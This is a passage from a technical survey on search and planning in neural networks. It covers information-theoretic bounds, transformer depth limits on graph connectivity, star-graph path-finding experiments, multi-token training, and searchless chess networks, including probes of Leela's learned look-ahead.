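The search shrinks because the sizes of its parts are added instead of multiplied. In the earlier example, if a check could confirm every fifth step, an unguided search would become four searches of 10⁵ paths each, or 400,000 paths in all. In theorem proving, such a check might be a useful lemma. Orseau and colleagues prove that, in the best case, q such restarting points reduce a search time of T to a time proportional to q times the q-th root of T.

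Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, state the counting argument in a form that includes such feedback. Suppose the best solution is equally likely to be any of N possibilities. Let I be the mutual information between the best solution and everything the search has recorded so far, which is the average amount by which the record reduces uncertainty about the solution. Then

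Pr[success] ≤ (I + log 2)/log N

This is a version of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Before the search, the uncertainty about the solution is log N. After the search gives its answer, there may still be uncertainty about whether the answer is right, which is at most log 2, and about which other candidate is right if it is wrong, which is at most the probability of error times log N. Information in the record must have removed the rest, and rearranging gives the bound. For 10²⁰ candidates, using base 2, log N is about 66.4 bits and log 2 is one bit, so a record that contains 20 bits about the solution allows a success rate of at most (20 + 1)/66.4, or 32 percent. A success rate of 90 percent requires at least 59 bits.

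Blind guessing is slow because each check provides so little information. A yes-or-no check provides a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. When a guess has one chance in 10²⁰ of being right, the answer is almost certain to be no, so the check provides about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits on average. At that rate, a 90 percent success rate takes at least 8.7 × 10¹⁹ guesses, close to the 9 × 10¹⁹ that blind guessing needs. A search gets more information from each attempt if it uses better questions or starts with better guesses.

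To measure the quality of a search, Astorga and colleagues define an effective branching factor. Run a search with a budget of B attempts and record how often it finds a good solution, p_hit. Then work out which success rate per attempt would give the same result if the attempts were independent, and take its reciprocal:

b = 1/(1 − (1 − p_hit)^(1/B))

If 16 attempts find a good solution 70 percent of the time, b is about 14. Despite its name, b is the average number of attempts per success, not the number of options at a step.

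The measurements used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on four kinds of optimization problem, including the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items within a limit. The model proposed steps, and a program removed any that broke the rules and merged proposals that described the same step in different words. The average was 15.0 with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the scores of finished attempts to decide where to try next, and 13.0 with beam search, which keeps only the best few partial solutions at each stage. These averages rose to 25.7 and 53.1, respectively, without the rule check, and to 25.3 and 82.9 without the merging.

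For comparison, a conventional solver that works through the possibilities systematically scored about 500. So even a small model with no special training for these problems concentrated its attempts on good solutions far more than systematic enumeration did. The conventional solver was still faster in actual time, because each of its attempts takes much less computation. Any solution within 5 percent of the best counted as good, and finding one is much easier than finding a unique answer.

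### Universal search and the value of past data

A policy has to get its information from somewhere. One way to see how much past experience can contribute is to start with a method that has none. Levin's universal search, published in 1973, works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs in parallel, gives each program of length l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, and checks whatever they output. If some program A solves the problem in time T_A, universal search solves it in time

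T ≤ 2^l(A) · T_A

where l(A) is the length of A in bits. Nobody has to know which program A is. The slowdown stays the same however large the problem gets, so in theory universal search is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor. That constant can be enormous. If A is 30 bits long, universal search is a billion times slower than A, and if A takes up 100 characters of 8 bits each, the factor is over 10²⁴⁰.

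In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) scores each candidate solution by the length of a program that produces it plus the logarithm of the program's running time, including the check. The score uses the program with the lowest total. Universal search can produce and check every candidate with a score up to k in time 2^k. A long proof may come up before a short one, because the short one can be much harder to find. Each unnecessary bit in the way programs are written doubles the search time.

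Levin doubts that the constant has to be huge. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", not for writing math articles, yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have a quite efficient and general method of guessing. He suggests that people's shared sense of what is neat or cumbersome may reflect such a method, but admits that this is just a feeling.

Learning can reduce the constant by making useful programs shorter. If many past solutions used the same routine, giving it a short name shortens every new program that uses it, so the search reaches those programs sooner. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a search of this kind, which solves problems one after another and reuses programs from earlier ones. Mathematicians gain the same advantage when they name a common series of steps, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

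Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, apply this to language models. They treat a chain of thought as a path and measure the time to find it by its length divided by its probability, as in Levin tree search. Let ℓ(h) be the log loss of a solution path h before training and ℓ(h|D) the loss after training on data D. Then

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)

They summarize this as "information is speed". An ideal learner gives the greatest possible speed-up. For that learner, the right-hand side becomes the algorithmic information that D and h share, which is the number of bits by which access to D shortens the shortest program that produces h. A hint with 10 relevant bits makes the search 1,024 times faster. In the example with 20 steps, the policy reduced the loss from 66.4 to 10.3 bits, so its training must have provided about 56 bits of information about the solution,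 and the search became about 8 × 10¹⁶ times faster.

The equation does little more than restate the Levin bound, since search time is inversely proportional to the path's probability. It is useful because it shifts the question from whether a predictor has seen the solution to how much its data have in common with the solution.

### When past data help

If every possible way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, the scores of the candidates already tested provide no information about the others. Every search method that never tests the same candidate twice then needs the same number of tests on average. If there is one solution among N candidates, that number is (N + 1)/2, whatever the order. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. They imply that a method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. Experience doesn't help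 when averaged over all possible problems, so the counting argument is right under this assumption.

Achille and Soatto derive a similar result under a milder assumption, that past and future solutions are independent draws from a distribution that favours solutions with short programs. The chance that n past solutions share more than k bits with a new one is then at most n · c · 2^(−k), for some constant c. A learner would need a number of examples proportional to 2^k to expect k bits of help, so learning would save almost nothing. For learning to save more, solutions must resemble one another as well as be simple.

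Real problems usually do, and Astorga and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on problems of assigning people to roles, with a solver rating each step. They tested how often the model's next step left the best solution reachable. On the hardest role problems, training raised this rate from 17.8 to 31.1 percent. The rate also rose on two kinds of problem not used in training, from 45.1 to 62.9 percent for satisfying as many logical conditions as possible, and from 24.8 to 28.3 percent for scheduling jobs on a machine. Training on mathematics or programming instead changed all three rates by less than two percentage points. In this experiment, past data helped with unseen problems, but how much depended on how closely the problems were related.

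How far this can go for long solutions is less certain. Achille and Soatto prove that data cannot provide more bits of help than the number of bits needed to describe the process that generated them, so learning from a simple source soon reaches a limit. They think human text is rich enough to avoid this limit. Their assumption is a version of Hilberg's conjecture that the information two long passages share grows roughly as the square root of their length. This could happen if text keeps referring to a practically endless stock of fixed facts, a few of them often and most of them rarely.

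Under that assumption, past text can supply only about 10 times as many bits for a solution 100 times longer, while the unguided search space, measured in bits, is 100 times larger. Learned guesses would then supply a smaller share of the bits needed as solutions got longer, and intermediate checks would matter more. But the conjecture is about ordinary text, and solutions can be more regular. For example, a short program can solve any Rubik's cube, and it determines every move however long the solution is.

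### Information and computation

The counting argument also doesn't distinguish a lack of information from a lack of computing time. When a puzzle has a unique solution, the question determines the answer, so someone who has read the question already has all log N bits in the information-theoretic sense. If the record I in the Fano bound includes the question, then I equals log N, and the bound allows a success probability of 1. The solver is still limited by how much it can compute before its first attempt, which the bound doesn't measure.

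Multiplication shows that a problem can have many candidate answers and still be easy to solve. The product of two 20-digit numbers has up to 40 digits, which leaves about 10⁴⁰ possible answers, or 133 bits. The method taught in school finds the right one with 400 single-digit multiplications and some additions, without testing any wrong candidates. Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged a seminar with the common belief that the work must grow with the square of the number of digits. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a method that is faster for large numbers. Levin concludes that common sense is a poor guide to which problems are hard.

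Inverting a cryptographic hash is at the other extreme. Achille and Soatto consider such a function with an n-bit input. A program that tries every input takes up to 2ⁿ steps. A program that guesses the first k bits and searches only the rest takes 2^(n−k) steps, but its guess is right with a probability of only 1/2^k. In both cases, the number of steps divided by the probability of success is 2ⁿ. Solved examples don't help either, unless they reveal a weakness in the function.

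Achille and Soatto conclude that a solver with a checker and unlimited time needs no training, because brute force will eventually find the answer. Training is useful only because time is limited. The bound for Levin tree search counts expansions but not the work of computing each prediction, so a good policy saves time only if its predictions take little compute. For the hash, a policy that gave every right step a probability of 1 would lead the search straight to the answer, but computing those probabilities would mean inverting the hash first. A language model has to compute each prediction in a single forward pass.

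## Finding a path in one pass through the network

The limit on consecutive steps in a forward pass does not depend on the length of the text. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions, an operation called attention, and then processes that information. All positions do this at the same time, so a longer text adds parallel work but no more consecutive steps.

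Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that every problem such a network can solve belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class is defined using circuits of threshold gates, each of which tests whether at least k, or at most k, of its input bits are 1. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it for inputs of every length n, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially with n and the longest chain of gates from input to output staying within a fixed limit. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have a precision proportional to log n bits, which is enough to point to any position in the text but not to encode a long text in a single number. Other researchers have reached the same class through formal logic, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) recounts.

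Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design that runs this much in parallel will face a similar limit, and running in parallel makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. Their result covers one pass and no longer holds if the model can read its own earlier output.

### Connectivity and the number of layers

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one given node to another. This is a basic form of search. If the nodes are the states of a puzzle and the links are its steps, a solution is a route from the starting state to the goal. Complexity theorists conjecture, but haven't proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't solve graph connectivity at every size. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that, if the conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly determine whether a route joins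 two nodes in an arbitrarily large graph. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a related difficulty for many machines working in parallel. On graphs with few links, every known method seems to need a number of communication rounds that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes.

A logarithm grows slowly, though. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed how a network can decide connectivity by repeated doubling. It first records which pairs of nodes have a direct link. A path of at most two links leads from i to j if some node k is at most one link from i and j is at most one link from k. Joining two of these paths gives every path of up to four links, and after ten doublings the network has covered every path of up to 1,024. Each doubling takes two layers and the rest of the work takes 18, so a graph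 with n nodes needs

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers, as in a small language model, are enough for 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space. That is about two million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so on large graphs a network would run out of positions long before it ran out of layers.

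A wider network is a poor substitute for a deeper one. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to report the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects after each shuffle. Doubling the number of shuffles required about 4.8 more layers. In networks with six layers, doubling the width let them handle only about seven more shuffles.

Some recent models may not have a fixed depth in the usual sense. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the problem. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a news report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) says GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. If the number of loops has a fixed maximum, the TC⁰ result still applies, but the network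 gets more steps from the same parameters.

### The star-graph task

These results are about what a network could compute with the right parameters. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a very easy path-finding task to test whether next-token training finds such parameters. Each graph has a start node with several separate paths of equal length leading away from it. For example, a graph might have two paths, 7→3→9→4→1 and 7→8→2→6→5. The model receives the eight links in random order, followed by the start node 7 and the goal 5, and has to write 7, 8, 2, 6, 5. The node numbers change from one problem to the next, so memorizing answers doesn't help.

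When working forward, only the first choice, between 3 and 8, is hard, because each later node has just one outgoing link. That choice is also easy if one starts from the goal, 5. The only link into 5 comes from 6, the only link into 6 comes from 2, and the only link into 2 comes from 8. This solution involves no search, since there is never more than one link to follow back.

In next-token training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, a setup called teacher forcing. When it predicts 2, it already has the 8, so it can find the link that starts at 8 and copy the other end. It can predict 6 and 5 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, its loss on these tokens is close to zero, so training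 on them no longer helps it learn to work back from the goal.

That leaves the first choice as the only token to learn from. With two paths, guessing gives a loss of one bit. To do better, the model has to chain three look-ups, and a mistake in any of them leads to an arbitrary node. A network that gets two of the three right therefore has about the same loss as one that guesses. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from such all-or-nothing feedback grows exponentially with the number of look-ups.

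They trained three models: a small transformer, a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary language, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Each trained on 200,000 graphs until it got all of them right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 50 percent with two paths and 20 percent with five. When the researchers put a random neighbour of the start node into the answer, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on some graphs with many paths.

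Changing the training confirmed the explanation. Models trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, could solve the task, because finding each node then took only one look-up from the node before it. Teacherless training keeps the usual order but replaces the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the model can't copy from them. In most cases this was too hard for the models to fit even the training data. But on some easier graphs they fit the training data and solved new problems too. There they learned the later nodes first, which suggests that they were working back from the goal.

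*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports the same failure on graphs with five paths, where next-token models stayed at about 20 percent accuracy. Diffusion language models, which start with a blanked-out answer and can fill in its tokens in orders other than left to right, reached near-perfect accuracy, though some training runs failed.

### Learning a predictor and running one

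Critics of language models often argue that small errors accumulate as a model writes a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this problem arises when the model is run. The model may still have learned to predict each next step very well, and a program that notices mistakes and backs up could then get a good plan out of it. On the star graph, however, the model never learns to predict the first step, even for the kind of problems it trained on.

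They conclude that no such program could then recover a plan from the model. They are right that the model has no plan, but a program could still find the path by searching, sampling answers until one ended at the goal. This would take two attempts on average with two paths and five with five. So few attempts are enough because a star graph offers only one real choice. If the path split in two at each of 20 steps and the model guessed every time, the program would need about a million attempts.

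A perfect next-token predictor would solve every star graph, since the right path is the only continuation with any probability. The models did not, even though a transformer of the same kind can represent the solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) therefore attributes the failure to optimization under the next-token objective, meaning that training doesn't reach parameters that would give a lower loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect the same failure in other tasks where a model has to plan a later token before an earlier one. One of their examples is a novel whose opening conflict depends on a backstory that the reader learns later, but they did not test this.

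### Merging paths layer by layer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got a much better result by choosing the training problems carefully. They gave small transformers a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and asked only for the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps the model has to search from the start to find the goal. Randomly generated graphs usually have a look-ahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did badly on problems with longer look-aheads. They then built a set of problems in which every look-ahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. After training on 883 million of these problems, a six-layer transformer solved almost all new problems on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

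To find out how, the researchers altered the network's attention and inputs piece by piece, recorded which changes affected the answer, and used the results to reconstruct the chain of operations behind each answer. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it. At each layer, attention merges this set with the set stored at one of the nodes it already contains. If the set for 1 contains 3 and the set for 3 contains 5, the network can add 5 to the set for 1. The distance the sets cover can double at every layer, much as in the theoretical construction, whereas a network that advanced one link per layer would reach only six links. The researchers found this method in almost all the examples they examined from the trained models, but not in an untrained network. The method counts as search because the network chooses between options based on where they lead, but it explores from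 all nodes in parallel rather than trying one option first and going back.

Among eight-layer networks, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks didn't reliably need less training to learn the task. Three layers were enough when the model could write out the steps of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, but learning still became harder as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers bigger will probably not give them a robust ability to search. However, their networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and they allow that much larger ones might behave differently.

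### How many steps models discover

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) again tested models on star graphs, this time including large language models. The models had to name only the first node on the right path, so there was no written path to copy from. Each model trained on paths of a single length, measured as the number of nodes after the start. The researchers call the steps latent because the model must carry them out in one forward pass.

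An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to handle three latent steps but not four, and adding layers, width or attention heads didn't help. This is consistent with the earlier failure, since the paths of length five in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments have four nodes after the start. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reached five steps after further training on the task. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so they turned off its written reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt. It reached seven steps. A model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of paths, even if it was unreliable.

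Increasing model size helped more with the number of paths than with their length. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten paths of three nodes, which larger models solved easily. But no model learned to solve graphs with just two paths of six nodes (13 nodes in all) when trained only on paths of that length.

Language models trained on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But some models trained on five-step problems did better than guessing on problems with up to eight steps. Their mistakes also differed from guesses, since many were nodes on the correct path but too close to the goal, as if the model had worked back from the goal and stopped early.

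When the models could write out the nodes on the way back, they solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. So the task is easy once a model has been shown the method and can write out its work.

The ceiling of seven applies to the models in this study and may not hold for newer ones. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that base models with lower loss on text are also better at reasoning without written steps (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*).

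### Easy problems first

A six-layer network handled a look-ahead of 20, while much larger models stopped at five or seven. Xu and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a network may be able to carry out a procedure that training does not discover. Saparov and colleagues' training set included both short and long problems, so a network could reduce its loss by learning to look one step ahead, then extend the same operation to two steps and three. Xu and colleagues deliberately removed the easier problems, so their models had to discover the whole procedure at once.

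As a rough calculation, suppose a network has ten candidate operations for each step and only one is right. If it gets no feedback until five steps are all correct, there are 100,000 combinations to consider. If it can master each length before moving on to the next, there are at most ten candidates at a time, or 50 in all. Intermediate checks shrink a search for a solution in the same way, but here training is searching for the network's parameters.

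Training on problems that are too hard can also keep a network from learning an exact method. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer in which each layer can triple the length of the paths it detects. They proved that L layers can decide connectivity perfectly as long as no shortest path between connected nodes is longer than 3^L links. If too many training graphs exceed that limit, the network can lower its loss by predicting that nodes with many links are connected to each other, and training strengthens this shortcut instead of the exact method. In an experiment, ordinary two-layer transformers were almost perfect on random graphs like those in training. Their accuracy was close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though these chains are within the theoretical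 limit of nine links. When the training data was restricted to graphs within the limit, the models learned the exact method.

### Is the star graph a fair test?

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the star-graph failure comes more from how the task is set up than from next-token prediction. Frydenlund first reproduced the failure with a fresh supply of training graphs, and small transformers failed even on graphs of nine nodes. Several small changes each made the task learnable: letting the goal during training be any node on the path, not only the last; including paths of different lengths in training; hiding some of the earlier tokens of the answer; and training on certain branching trees, then testing on star graphs.

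These changes all give the model simpler versions of the same problem. When the goal is close to the start, the model needs only a short chain of look-ups, which it can then build on. Some of the changes leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the models first had to list the first and last node of every path, in an order that determined which path to work on next. This removed the need to choose a path, but only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is putting a path together from shuffled links, not planning.

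The order of the links matters too. In an ordinary language model, each position can read only from earlier positions, so a link can't use information from links that come later in the list. When Frydenlund kept the links of each path in order, but still mixed them with links from other paths, models could learn the original task on small graphs.

This convincingly answers the claim that next-token training can't teach a model to look ahead. But none of the changes kept working as the graphs grew, so it doesn't show that such training teaches looking ahead well. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, which should help, but not every hard problem in it comes with easier versions.

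### Predicting several tokens at once

Another way to improve the training signal is to make the model predict further ahead. In multi-token prediction, the network predicts the next k tokens at every position, with a separate output for each. Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained models this way in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), but used only the first output in testing, so the models still wrote one token at a time. On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent accuracy however much data they received. Training models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 percent with half a million examples.

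They worked out the reason in a two-layer network on the smallest version of the task, where the answer is the start, one middle node and the goal. The model's second output has to predict the goal before the model writes the middle node, and it can copy the goal from the question. This teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the node that links to it. With next-token training, both layers have to learn their parts together, and neither part is useful without the other. The researchers saw a similar attention pattern in an eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs.

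Training models to predict several tokens also helps when the Clever Hans cheat isn't possible. Huang and colleagues used trees that branch at every intermediate node, where copying the next link can't give the answer. On these trees, next-token models improved with more data and more parameters, but models trained to predict several tokens did better in most settings. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy only slightly on Countdown, from 60.3 to 64.9 percent, but raised it from 10.4 to 87.5 percent on satisfiability problems with three variables in each condition.

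*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that teacherless training had an advantage over next-token training on tasks with many right answers. One of these tasks resembles inventing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer needs the punchline in mind before choosing shoes and spies, even though it comes last. In the abstract version, a model learns which items belong to which groups, then has to produce new examples of two items followed by their group. Teacherless training produced more answers that were valid, original and different from one another, and fewer copies of the training data. Next-token training partly worked, so the researchers describe its weakness here as inefficient use of data, in contrast to its complete failure on star graphs.

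The star graph is also unusual because a model can choose the right path only by tracing the links, since a node's number is unrelated to where its path leads. Xu and colleagues chose the task for this reason, and Frydenlund warns against treating it as a stand-in for search in general. A chess position or the first line of a rhyme contains familiar patterns that help predict what should follow, and a network that has learned those patterns may need far fewer steps.

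## Predicting what a search would have found

Chess is the best-studied test of how far familiar patterns can replace search. Strong chess engines find good moves by searching, so researchers can use them to generate as many solved positions as computing time allows. This makes amortised search easy to set up. Researchers run a compute-intensive search on many positions, train a network to predict the results, and then let the network play from its predictions alone.

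### Learning from Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained transformers to predict the results of searches by the chess engine Stockfish 16. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for a twentieth of a second and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

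The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal intervals and trained transformers to predict the right interval for a given position and move. The training minimized a smoothed form of log loss, so it closely resembled next-token training, with Stockfish's evaluation as the target instead of the next word. The networks learned what to play entirely from these evaluations. The human games supplied only the positions, whereas the chess models in *Transcendence* learned to predict human moves.

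To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move (typically about 30) and plays the one with the highest predicted value. The system still compares alternatives one move deep, but it predicts their value instead of exploring the moves that follow.

The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. In blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes, it reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which the researchers call grandmaster level. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91 percent. The network also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, solved 66.5 percent. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

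The network's Lichess rating was much lower against other programs than against people. It reached 2299 against programs, while Stockfish, with the same time limit as in the training data, reached 2713. At that difference, Stockfish should score about 92 percent against the network. Stockfish also failed on 0.2 percent of the puzzles, compared with 4.6 percent for the network. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the network's lower rating against programs. People resign in hopeless positions while programs play on, ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

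When an opponent plays on in a lost position, the network may switch from one winning plan to another until it draws or even loses. Its training data gave every forced win a value of 100 percent, however many moves it took, so the network can't tell a quick win from a slow one. It also has no record of its earlier choices. A search finds a whole line of play, but the training labels kept only its value, so the network never learned a plan to follow. To prevent the switching, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win.

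### Searchless chess in 2026

Later networks play slightly better with far less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that uses the 64 squares of the board as its tokens and adjusts its attention to the ways pieces move. The researchers trained it on games that the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, and the network learned to predict how the search had divided its visits among the possible moves, so it can choose a move in a single forward pass. In a tournament with Ruoss's largest network, whose rating the researchers fixed at 2299, the new network reached 2374 with about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. On puzzles, the two networks were almost equal.

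The new network is less reliable when a win takes more moves. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski report in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that it solved 99.9 percent of forced mates in one move, 98.8 percent in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the first correct move, so dividing each figure by the one before it gives a rough estimate of the network's accuracy on the first move alone. That estimate falls from about 99 percent for a mate in two to about 75 percent for a mate in five.

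Miłosz and colleagues also doubt that "grandmaster" is the right word for such networks. The evidence for that label comes from online blitz and games between programs, and nobody has tested the networks in long games. When the researchers trained the network further with reinforcement learning, using games against itself without search, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent and its playing strength rose by at most about 17 rating points. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8 percent of them but lost 258 rating points, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to overall strength.

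Search still makes a good predictor much stronger. One network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1,658 when it played from its predictions alone and 3,251 when it guided a program that made 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrank as searching increased, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. Better prediction also helps engines that search. Monroe and colleagues found that their network made the full Leela engine over 100 points stronger than an older network did, and versions of Leela with the new design beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

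Prediction is also weaker than search in unusual positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a network with 270 million parameters, trained to predict Stockfish's best move. Its training data excluded positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. On ordinary test positions, all its moves were legal and 56.3 percent matched Stockfish's first choice. On positions with extra pieces, 97.2 percent were legal but only 30.5 percent matched. The drop was smaller on puzzles, where the network fully solved 58.8 percent of ordinary ones and 54.7 percent of those from unusual positions.

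The researchers also built artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. On these boards, 90.2 percent of the network's moves were legal, but only 13.8 percent were among Stockfish's top ten. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, the network played worse than engines that search. The network has clearly learned more than a list of positions, but a search program can apply the rules just as easily to a board with 15 knights as to an ordinary one.

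### Looking for future moves inside Leela

A network could play this well by recognizing patterns, by working out future moves internally, or both. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between habryka and dxu, dxu argued that some internal look-ahead is likely. The network in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is based, outputs probabilities only for the next move. But it learned those probabilities from a search, so dxu expected its computation to include something like looking past the next move. habryka replied that the network might instead have a heuristic model of the search, and that either the look-ahead or the model would have to fit into one forward pass.

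Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied an earlier Leela network without any external search. The network had 109 million parameters in 15 layers and had learned from the results of searches guided by a previous network. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker Leela network didn't, since these were more likely to require calculation. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

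If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook move before White has moved the knight. To test this, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. In 92 percent of puzzles, the probe correctly identified the square where the third move would land from the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 percent of puzzles when trained on a network with random parameters, so the probe could not have computed the move by itself.

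A probe can show that information is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. When they copied the third move's destination square at layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

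They also found a component that carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. One number in that component, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, controlled how much information passed between those two squares. Setting it to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 percent or lower. These results are hard to explain if the network responds only to the current arrangement of the pieces.

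An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) ran later experiments on the same network. Probes found signs of the opponent's replies, but changing the activations on those squares had no significant direct effect. The network may not use this information, or it may use it across many components, so that changing one square doesn't disrupt the process.

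### Why look-ahead is less than search

Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compared several lines of play, which is a stronger ability than following one promising line. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, usually because the first move was a sacrifice. A network could learn to calculate common sequences, such as a sacrifice followed by a capture and checkmate, without having a method that works for positions in general.

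Cruz narrowed this gap. Probes could still detect the player's fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit. Some components handled the third and fifth moves in much the same way, so the network hadn't just learned a separate method for each distance. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly divided between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is evidence that the consequences of alternatives affect its choice, which is part of search.

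But the mechanisms depended heavily on the type of position. One component mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another when it didn't. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The network also can't compute for longer on a harder position, and nobody has shown that it can use the same mechanisms for a new goal. It seems to have learned a limited form of search for the kinds of position that were common in its training data.

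A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the right move but the final output was wrong. Probes and interventions gave results similar to those on solved puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of these puzzles, and the last layers generally favoured safer play. When the researchers shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had missed.

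When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits, so the errors did not come from the search that taught the network. The network had apparently learned a preference for safety that works in most positions, and here that preference outweighed its own calculation. Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

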